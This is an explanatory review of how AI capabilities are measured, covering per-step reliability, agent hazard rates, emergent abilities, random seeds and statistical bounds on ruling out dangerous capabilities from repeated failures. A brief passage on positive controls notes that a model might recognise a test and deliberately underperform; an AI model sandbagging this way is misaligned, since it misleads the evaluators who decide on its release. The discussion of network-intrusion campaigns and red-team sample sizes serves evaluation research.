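With p at 0.80, an agent that never notices its failures completes all 20 steps 1.2% of the time. If it notices half of them, the figure is about 8%, and if it notices all of them, 44%. A model could therefore start scoring above zero by learning to check its work, without getting any better at the individual steps. Some errors allow no second try, such as an action that alerts a network's defender.

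Models seem to have improved at recovering from mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers read transcripts of agents' runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than an older GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat actions that did not work.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR's study measured each agent by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time. Task length here means the time a human needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success rates fall as tasks get longer: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, whatever it has already completed. This chance of failing next, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate in survival analysis, the branch of statistics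 that studies how long things last.

With a constant hazard rate, the time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. For a task of length t and a horizon of h,

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at half of day-long tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks. He reasons, as in the 20-step example, that a longer task contains more subtasks and that failing any of them fails the whole task. The model fit METR's data reasonably well, which he took as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

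If he is right, steady growth in the horizon would produce a run of zeros and then a rapid rise. Consider a ten-hour task and four successive models with horizons of one, two, four and eight hours. Their success rates would be 0.1%, 3%, 18% and 42%. If each of the first two models made ten attempts, all of them would probably fail. At the seven-month doubling time that METR had estimated, the horizon would grow from one hour to eight in 21 months.

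The constant rate did not survive closer analysis. It predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50%, whereas METR found it to be four to six times shorter. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, κ, that lets the hazard rate change during a task:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

The rate is constant if κ equals 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is smaller. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Bigger models had a lower failure rate overall, but their κ was no lower. Ord accepted the result and withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

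The difference is large for tasks well beyond an agent's horizon, which are the tasks that produce zeros. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a κ of 0.6 would complete a ten-hour task about 6% of the time, roughly 60 times as often as the constant-rate model predicts. Hamilton cautions that the data are limited, particularly for weak models that fail at the start, and that METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull.

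The curve also may not describe what happens within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks can produce the same falling curve even if the hazard rate within each task is constant, as long as some tasks are harder per minute than others. The agent fails early on the hard tasks, so the ones it survives for longer are mostly the easier ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

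Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on hour-long tasks. If each run is an independent coin toss, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent can always do half of the tasks and never the other half, both runs will succeed half the time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

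Zhao's own analysis of the repeated runs does not support a falling hazard rate. It contradicts one for the five frontier models in METR's earlier data release, while in the later release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. All of these results rest on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

This counts against the view that zeros hide progress. If an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks, the formula for independent steps overstates how much extra attempts would help on those tasks. Ten failures at one task may then be due to something specific that the agent cannot do. Zhao concludes that settling the question would take experiments that test the same task at several lengths.

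### An experiment on length alone

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran an experiment of that kind. They began with the same compounding formula, solved for the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. Small gains on a short test can therefore mean that a model can finish much longer tasks. This is the most optimistic form of the hidden-progress argument.

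To see whether real models follow the formula, they built a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than small ones, although their first-step scores were almost the same.

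The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. The growing length of the text caused part of this decline. The researchers isolated another cause by inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model saw in its own history, the more errors it made at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it is the opposite of recovery. Because of it, a score on a short task can make a model look closer to finishing a long one than it is.

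Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Training a model to reason also greatly increased the number of steps it could complete in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps when answering directly, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

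The step from V3 to R1 is hard to describe as steady progress hidden by the scoring. On a test of 50 additions in one turn, V3 would have scored zero and R1 would have passed, because of a change in training method that V3's results gave no sign of. The experiment supports the claim that failure on a long task can hide competence at every step, but not the claim that the length of task a model can manage must grow gradually. Sinha and colleagues note that their task is artificial, and that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

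### Whether a smoother score changes the danger

Dangerous outcomes may increase abruptly even if the underlying ability improves smoothly. An attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over. In the table above, raising per-step reliability from 0.80 to 0.95 makes full success about thirty times as likely. Recording the average number of steps completed makes the graph smoother but does not change this increase in successful attacks.

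Wei made this objection about language models in general in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would be little evidence of whether the model can add. He argued that exact match is a harsh metric but measures what people care about in many tasks.

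The objection is weaker for attacks than for arithmetic, since some intermediate results, such as a stolen password, are harmful in themselves. It is correct for tasks where only the finished product is dangerous. People who favour smoother metrics mostly accept this, but argue that these metrics provide a warning. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, so that a rise in the harsher score does not come as a surprise. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) made a much stronger claim in its article on their work, under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

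Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it made the harsher one predictable, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Researchers have since tried to provide it, for example with PassUntil, which keeps sampling a model's answers until one is correct.

A warning also has to indicate roughly how close the danger is, and reliability per step is not enough to show that. Two models that both complete 80% of steps on the first try have the same partial score, but their rates of full success on the 20-step task can differ nearly fortyfold, depending on how often they notice a failure and retry. Testers who want to use partial credit as a warning therefore also need to measure recovery, by letting runs continue after a mistake and recording what the model does next.

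## The view that some abilities do arrive suddenly

Supporters of this view accept that harsh scoring can turn smooth improvement into a jump, but they deny that it explains every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), lists four tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit: modular arithmetic, identifying chemical elements, translating between French and English, and transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet.

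### How large a jump has to be

Schaeffer and colleagues found that few BIG-Bench metrics show emergent abilities, but this finding depends on how large a jump must be to count as emergent. Their emergence score divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the median change from one model size to the next, and they required a score above 100 to count an ability as emergent.

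Berti and colleagues object that this is too strict. In their example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10. Dividing the range of 85 by that median gives an emergence score of only 8.5. An even rise across four models would give 3. For the emergence score to pass 100 with the same range, the median step would have to be smaller than 0.85 points, so the smaller models would have to score almost the same.

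The threshold is arbitrary, but the example is not a strong case against it. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count as emergent, but their own example scores below 20. They do not redo the BIG-Bench count with a lower threshold, so the effect on the original finding is unknown. The example also differs from a run of zeros, because a tester who had seen 5%, 10% and 20% would have known that the ability was growing, even if 90% came as a surprise.

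### A tipping point in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted performance against pre-training loss (the average cross-entropy loss on the training text) instead of model size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger model trained on less.

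The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens, and tested copies saved at regular intervals on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, at which point a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 11%. These four were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens each, all stayed close to guessing on these four benchmarks, so testing only those models would have revealed no trend to extrapolate.

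To check whether the scoring caused this pattern, the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score in its full form, which covers the wrong options too. For a question with C options,

Brier score = Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²

where j runs from 1 to C, ŷⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, and lower is better.

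The Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. If a model always puts all its probability on option A, and A is correct a quarter of the time, its average score is 1.5. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so Du and colleagues treat 0.75 as the level of guessing. The score did improve before the tipping point, but it did not fall below 0.75 until the loss passed the threshold. The probability of the correct option also began to rise only then.

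Du and colleagues use the same reasoning to challenge the LaMDA comparison, in which jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. The published values were so low that Du's group suspects the scores had been divided by the number of options. Guessing would then score 0.25 on a two-option task and 0.1875 on a four-option task, and by that standard only the largest model did better than guessing. The smaller models may have improved smoothly because they spread their probabilities more evenly across the options. This is a guess about another group's calculation, but it fits the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that some of the improvement in loss on multiple-choice tasks did not come from telling right answers from wrong ones.

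Du and colleagues then express the tipping point as a formula. Suppose that an ability appears only when the loss falls below a threshold η. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters follows a scaling law, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove and N₀ and α are constants:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Setting the loss equal to η shows that the ability appears once N exceeds

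N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A developer can estimate the constants in the scaling law from small models. But the task scores of models below the threshold contain no information about η, so the developer cannot calculate the model size at which the ability will appear.

The evidence from Du and colleagues has limits. Scores rose gradually after the tipping point rather than jumping, so a developer who tested often would see the rise begin. On MMLU, the tipping point may also mark where a model learns to handle multiple-choice questions rather than where it learns the subjects. GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, but the researchers scored it only by exact match, which could explain the flat stretch there.

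Loss does not fully predict a model's abilities either. Du and colleagues warn that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text, so the figure of 2.2 does not carry over to other developers' models. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who trained one version of Llama 2 further on Basque text alone and another on Basque mixed with some English. The two versions became equally good at predicting Basque, but only the version trained with some English showed a sudden gain on Basque benchmarks, of eight points within 2,000 training steps. The other had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

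Another experiment in the survey found a jump in the loss itself, which switching to a continuous metric cannot remove. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but it learned them above that share. The researchers' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training uses it where it reduces the loss most, so rare material gets almost no capacity until learning it becomes worthwhile.

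### The same design trained many times

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so a graph of scores against model size normally shows the result from a single seed at each size.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained models from 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes, the results split into two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others mostly failing, although all the models of a given size had the same architecture, data and training settings. More of the runs succeeded as size increased.

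This can mislead. Suppose that a model scores 90% if it has learned an ability and 2% if it has not, and that larger models are more likely to learn it.

| Model size | Share of runs that learn the ability | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Medium | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| Large | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but no model scores near 55%. Someone who trains one model at each size is most likely to get scores of 2%, 2%, 90% and 90%, and could conclude that the ability requires a large model, even though three in ten medium models have it. A less typical run of the same experiment would put the jump at a different size.

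Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters. For each answer, they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, then averaged this over all answers. This continuous error score still showed two clusters. Both older views are therefore partly right, because each model either has the ability or lacks it, but the probability of acquiring it changes gradually with size.

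One change was abrupt even across all the runs. Highly successful models first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. The researchers interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task, and both were well below the size at which most runs succeeded. In a separate counting task, models with a single layer never succeeded on sequences longer than those in training, however wide the researchers made them. That looks like a real barrier, although adding layers removed it.

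To test larger language models affordably, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10%, the copies split into a cluster scoring near zero and a cluster scoring at least 25%, the level of guessing. With more than 20%, all of them scored roughly at that level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so with only 10%.

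The copies near zero were failing to produce a valid multiple-choice answer, so their scores barely measured their knowledge. The loss on the answers also formed clusters, and it separated groups of low-scoring models that had similar accuracy. This supports the claim that all-or-nothing scoring hides differences among low-scoring models, but those differences did not form a smooth scale.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result over the course of training. Its experiments use language models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds at each size. Abilities appeared sharply and at random, when a model learned the attention patterns (which earlier words to draw on) that a task needs.

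Evidence from large collections of models suggests that abilities arrive gradually. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But their curves average many models with different designs and training data. If each type of model gained an ability suddenly but at a different size, the average would still be smooth.

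A tester who has recorded ten failures can't learn from further attempts what another training run of the same design would have produced, because those attempts only sample the same trained model again. If 30% of such runs acquire the ability, a developer could train one model that fails every attempt and then another that has the ability, without adding any parameters. Nobody has shown that frontier models vary this much on dangerous tasks, because nobody has trained enough copies of one to find out.

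### A sudden change in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change during the training of one small model. A phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a system, as when water boils. Their model had 3.6 million parameters and learned to write one character at a time from about a million characters of Shakespeare. They trained it five times, each from a different random seed, and classed each word it produced as correct if it occurred in the training text and incorrect if not.

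Between epochs 230 and 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the average length of correct words began to rise sharply, from about 1.5 characters towards 2.5. The variety of incorrect words peaked at about the same time and then collapsed. The loss curves showed no similarly abrupt change. Hong and Hong conclude that the model reorganised internally, and that several independent continuous measures confirm this.

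The measures are less independent than they appear, because they all start by marking each word as correct or incorrect. A word is correct only if all its letters are, so steady improvement at predicting letters would make accuracy on whole words rise faster, for the same reason that whole answers improve faster than single tokens.

Their main statistic has a similar problem. It is the variance of the number of correct words in a 21-word window, divided by the mean. They report that this ratio started near 1 for correct words and fell, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. If each word is correct independently with probability q, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect words. The rising share of correct words would then explain both changes, so they would not be separate evidence of a reorganisation.

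Hong and Hong acknowledge that they studied one architecture and one dataset, that models in practical use do not read text character by character, and that they did not look inside the network. They used only one model size, so their study cannot test whether results from smaller models would have predicted a larger model's abilities. The study is weaker evidence for sudden abilities than the experiments with many seeds.

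### Progress beneath a flat score

Two studies of training found what was happening while a score stayed flat. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) used a puzzle in which partial knowledge does not improve the score. Each example is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and the answer is whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. A network that has found all but one of the positions can still do no better than guessing, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

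A variety of networks learned such puzzles abruptly after a long period without visible improvement. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that training gradually strengthens the correct solution throughout this period, rather than searching at random until it happens on the right set. Neither the error rate nor the loss reflects this progress, so replacing accuracy with a standard continuous metric would not have revealed it.

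The other study concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but much later, and abruptly, starts to answer new ones correctly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) examined a small transformer that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 positions, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The transformer's accuracy on the training examples soon reached 100%, while its accuracy on new sums stayed low for a long time before it jumped.

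By taking the trained network apart, they found that it represents the two numbers as waves of a few key frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. They then built two measures from this algorithm:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after the researchers remove every frequency except the key ones. It shows how well the general method works alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss after they remove only the key frequencies. It shows how far the network can get without the general method.

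Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on new sums jumped. During training, the network first memorised the examples, then built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the jump came in this last phase because interference from the memorised answers had been masking the general method.

Both studies support the idea of hidden progress, since in each case the network was improving while its score was flat. But a tester at the time could not have used the measures that revealed the improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues, for example, had to know the algorithm before they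 could track how it formed.

A measure from one model might still give warning about the next if both learn the task in the same way, but they may not, even for modular addition. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work in which transformers learned it by either of two algorithms, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", and a measure built for one could miss the other. It is also unclear how closely grokking resembles the training of large language models, which see most of their text only once and so have less chance to memorise it.

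### What remains in dispute

Some of the disagreement disappears once people specify what is supposed to be sudden. A score can jump while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly, and one model can acquire an ability abruptly while the share of successful runs grows gradually. Both sides can accept these points. Berti and colleagues also report an argument by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) that no performance curve can settle whether an ability is emergent, because emergence requires a new internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. That may be the right definition for a science of networks, but someone deciding whether to release a model still needs to know whether a measure chosen in advance would have given warning.

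*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a way to test this. Researchers rescore a benchmark with a continuous metric, fit a curve to the models below the jump, predict the size at which the jump will occur, and compare the prediction with what happens. If the continuous metric also jumps, the scoring did not cause the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends further checks, such as analysing easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them.

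Someone who already knows where the jump occurred can probably find a continuous metric that rose beforehand, if there are enough to choose from. A fair experiment would therefore fix the metrics and the forecasting method in advance, train models from perhaps 30 random seeds at each of several sizes, and keep the largest models out of the analysis until the researchers had published their forecasts.

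If scoring hides steady progress, the chosen metrics should rise in nearly every run while the task score is still zero, and the forecasts for the larger models should be roughly right. If some abilities arrive suddenly, the metrics should stay at the level of guessing until the ability appears, and the forecasts should fail. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead be able to forecast the share of runs that will acquire an ability, but not whether a particular run will. Even 30 seeds would give only a rough estimate of that share. If 10% of runs acquire an ability, there is about a 4% chance that none of the 30 will.

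For now, such an experiment is affordable only with small models. Zhao and colleagues used a much cheaper method, replacing the last layers of existing Qwen models, but the original models could already answer MMLU questions. Their method therefore tests how a model regains an ability, which may differ from how it first acquires it.

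## How much a run of failures can rule out

If a model fails every attempt at a task, its true success rate could still be anywhere from zero up to some maximum. More failures lower that maximum, but more slowly than most people expect.

### The bound from zero successes

Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that still fits the record, a tester picks a small probability α, usually 5%, and discards every p that would have given a clean sheet less than that chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for p gives the upper bound:

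p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For ten failures and α = 0.05, the bound is 26%. Testers call this a 95% confidence bound because a model with a success rate above 26% would fail ten times in a row in fewer than 5% of tests. The probability that the rate is below 26% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed before the test.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Robotics researchers use the same bound to limit the failure rate after a run of successes. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a robot that never fails in 20 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 13.9%.

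The bound for a campaign follows directly. If n test attempts all failed, the highest chance that a campaign of B independent attempts succeeds at least once is

1 − α^(B/n)

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate per attempt | 3/n | Highest chance that a campaign of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 95% |
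| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 3% |

If the campaign is as long as the test, B/n equals 1 and the bound is always 95%. A developer who has watched a model fail 300 times therefore cannot rule out, at the usual confidence level, a 95% chance that an attacker with 300 attempts would succeed. To bring the bound for 100 attempts down to 5%, the developer would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

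### Independent attempts under the same conditions

The formula treats attempts as independent. Failures that share a cause provide less information than independent ones. If a broken server causes ten failures, they are no more informative than one. Test questions can also be related, since benchmark makers often write many prompts from one template.

Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If the prompts come in groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly the outcomes within a group resemble each other, then n prompts are worth roughly

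n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, 300 prompts are worth about 88, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3.4% instead of 1%. Kaur describes the correction as a rough guide and recommends a model of the dependence for the actual bound.

Counting trials gets harder when a person or program adapts to the model's answers. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

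The bound also applies only to the elicitation used in the test. The success rate depends on the prompts, tools, scoring rule and number of steps allowed, as well as on the model. The earlier failures therefore set no limit on the success rate an attacker could get with better scaffolding.

How strongly ten failures suggest that a model lacks an ability depends on how often a model with the ability would succeed under the same conditions. If such a model would succeed in 30% of attempts, and a model without the ability never would, ten failures reduce the odds that the tested model has the ability by a factor of about 35. If a capable model would succeed in only 2% of attempts, perhaps because the tools are poor, ten failures barely change the odds.

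Testers can measure this rate with a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test detects the ability in them. The control can mislead if the new model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms while the reference model does not. For the most dangerous tasks, there may be no capable model to use as a control.

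### One task and a family of tasks

Developers usually want to make a claim about a kind of activity, such as breaking into company networks, and a test covers only a few examples of it. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty by treating an evaluation as two draws, first of a task from a population of tasks and then of an attempt at that task. If a test has M tasks, the variance of the average score is

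(τ² + v) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and v is the average variance due to the limited number of attempts per task. More attempts at the same tasks reduce v but leave τ² unchanged. An all-zero record makes both terms look like zero, which would wrongly suggest perfect certainty, so testers need the exact bound here too.

How much 300 failures can rule out depends on how they are spread across tasks. If a model fails 60 times at each of five tasks, its success rate on each one is bounded at about 5%. But if the testers drew those five tasks at random from a large family, the model could still solve up to 45% of the family's tasks every time, because five random draws would miss all of those solvable tasks 5% of the time. If the model instead fails once at each of 300 randomly drawn tasks, the testers learn little about any one task but can bound the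 average success rate across the family at about 1%.

Even that average may not be very reassuring, because the model could either fail nearly every time at every task or reliably solve one task in a hundred. An attacker who can choose the target will look for the one it can solve.

Real test sets are not random samples either. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score predicts results on other questions from the same set, and real-world tasks do not come from it. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check the benchmarks against.

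### A record of 83 unsolved tasks

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, November 2026) gives an example of repeated failures on the same tasks, from experiments with a small coding agent built on Google's Gemma 4 E4B model. The tasks are harmless. The agent has to fix a reported problem in a public Python project, and a fix counts if it passes hidden tests. AI agents ran the experiments and wrote the text, but the results of every run are public.

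The original agent made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks. It solved 10 of them every time and never solved 83. Two modified versions, which ran in the same sessions, made another eight attempts between them at each of those 83 tasks. They solved seven of the tasks at least once, with 10 successes in 664 runs. No version solved the other 76 in 16 attempts.

Nguyen does not credit the modifications for the successes. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight runs 43% of the time, so the original agent would also be expected to have a few successes in another eight runs. Eight failures on one task show only that the agent's success rate on it is below 31%, at 95% confidence.

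The record also shows how pooling failures across tasks can go wrong. The original agent failed all 664 of its runs on the 83 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 0.45% on its success rate under the formula. The modified agents succeeded in 1.5% of their runs on these tasks, more than three times the bound. The modifications could explain part of the difference, but the bound was invalid anyway, because the 83 tasks were selected for having no successes and the formula is valid only for tasks chosen before anyone sees the results. A developer could easily make the same mistake with dangerous capabilities by collecting all the tasks on which a model scored zero and treating the total number of failures as one long run.

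The results also clustered heavily by task. The original agent succeeded in about 20% of its runs overall. If it had succeeded at that rate on every task, fewer than 25 of the 128 tasks would have stayed unsolved after eight runs, but 83 did. Probably most of the 83 are well out of this agent's reach and a few are tasks it solves rarely. Eight failures are too few to tell which are which. Time limits explain almost none of the failures on the main test machine. In 93% of the unsolved runs there, the agent submitted a fix that failed the tests.

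### Absence as a claim to be tested

A developer can ask how much testing would justify the claim that a model lacks an ability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester first sets a safety threshold p₀, the lowest success rate that would be worrying. The tester then assumes that the model's success rate is at least p₀, and may conclude that it is lower only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

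If every attempt fails, this requires (1 − p₀)ⁿ to be no greater than α. At a threshold p₀ of 5%, the tester needs 59 failures in a row, and at 1%, 299. Ten attempts can't establish absence at either threshold, even if the model fails every time. This is an extreme case of what statisticians call an underpowered test, one with little chance of reaching the right conclusion.

A test can also be too strict about single successes. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, far below a threshold of 1%, would still succeed at least once in 299 attempts about a quarter of the time, and the tester could not then conclude that its rate was below the threshold. A plan that allows one success needs 473 attempts to support that conclusion.

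Sequential testing can reduce the number of attempts needed. The tester reassesses the evidence after each attempt and stops once it is strong enough in either direction. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent. *Physical AI* cites a reduction of up to 32% for a similar method of comparing robot control systems.

However, the saving cannot reduce the minimum number of straight failures needed to rule out a given success rate. If a procedure declared a capability absent at the 1% threshold after only 200 straight failures, a model with a 1% success rate would be declared to lack it at least 13% of the time. So the savings must be relative to larger test plans that allow an occasional success.

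Testing many abilities further increases the number of failures needed to rule each one out. If a developer tests ten abilities and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, the chance of at least one false claim of absence can reach 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt one remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. With ten abilities and a success-rate threshold of 1%, the developer then needs 528 failures per ability instead of 299.

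Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported a capability as absent were underpowered. They inferred the thresholds from the accompanying policy claims, so this finding depends on how one reads those claims. Developers could remove that doubt by naming a threshold in advance.

Kaur found a similar shortage in eight public test suites, most of which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests rather than what it can do. Seven had at least 299 items, enough to rule out a 1% rate if the items are independent. The largest had 2,100, but ruling out a 0.1% rate takes 2,995. In a preliminary review of nine documents published by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

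Kaur nevertheless thinks critics undervalue tests with no harmful answers, and claims that such a result can outweigh a single observed harm. In the example, 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, which favours a harm rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about 14 to 1. One harmful answer would also favour the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% should have produced around five. If the question is whether the model can produce the harm at all, one reproducible success settles it, and Kaur agrees that a clean result then counts for almost nothing.

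### What a failed attempt erases

When a task has several stages, the risk over a campaign also depends on what happens after a failure. An intruder who triggers an alarm may have to start again from outside the network, but one who already has a working password may be able to keep using it.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model a task as a chain of milestones that an agent must pass in order. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt. Under full reset, any failure returns the agent to the beginning. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, and a failure uses up only that attempt. Their main example is the four-milestone Gemini record, which has ten failures at each milestone. They analyse it at 97.5% confidence.

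They begin by finding which milestone success rates fit the forty failures. The chance of the whole record must be at least 2.5%, or one in 40. If all four rates are equal, each can be at most

1 − (1/40)^(1/40) = 8.8%

One milestone could have a pass rate as high as 31%, but only if the rates for the other three were close to zero, and the agent has to pass all four.

Under full reset, the agent finishes only if it succeeds four times in a row. At 8.8% per milestone, a given sequence of four attempts does so with a probability of 0.088⁴, about one in 16,600. A campaign of B attempts contains B − 3 places where such a sequence could begin, so the chance of completing the task is at most

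(B − 3) × 0.088⁴

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The formula overcounts slightly, because a successful sequence can begin only when the agent is back at the first milestone. A computer-assisted calculation that avoids the overcounting raises the limit to 185 attempts. At 186, the risk with four equal rates is just above 1%.

Under full retention, the four successes can come at any point in the campaign. If each attempt has an 8.8% chance of success, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the forty failures rule out a risk above 1% only for campaigns of up to ten attempts. The contrast with full reset is greater in a longer campaign. Over 100 attempts, the same forty failures give an upper bound on the risk of about 0.6% under full reset and 98% under full retention.

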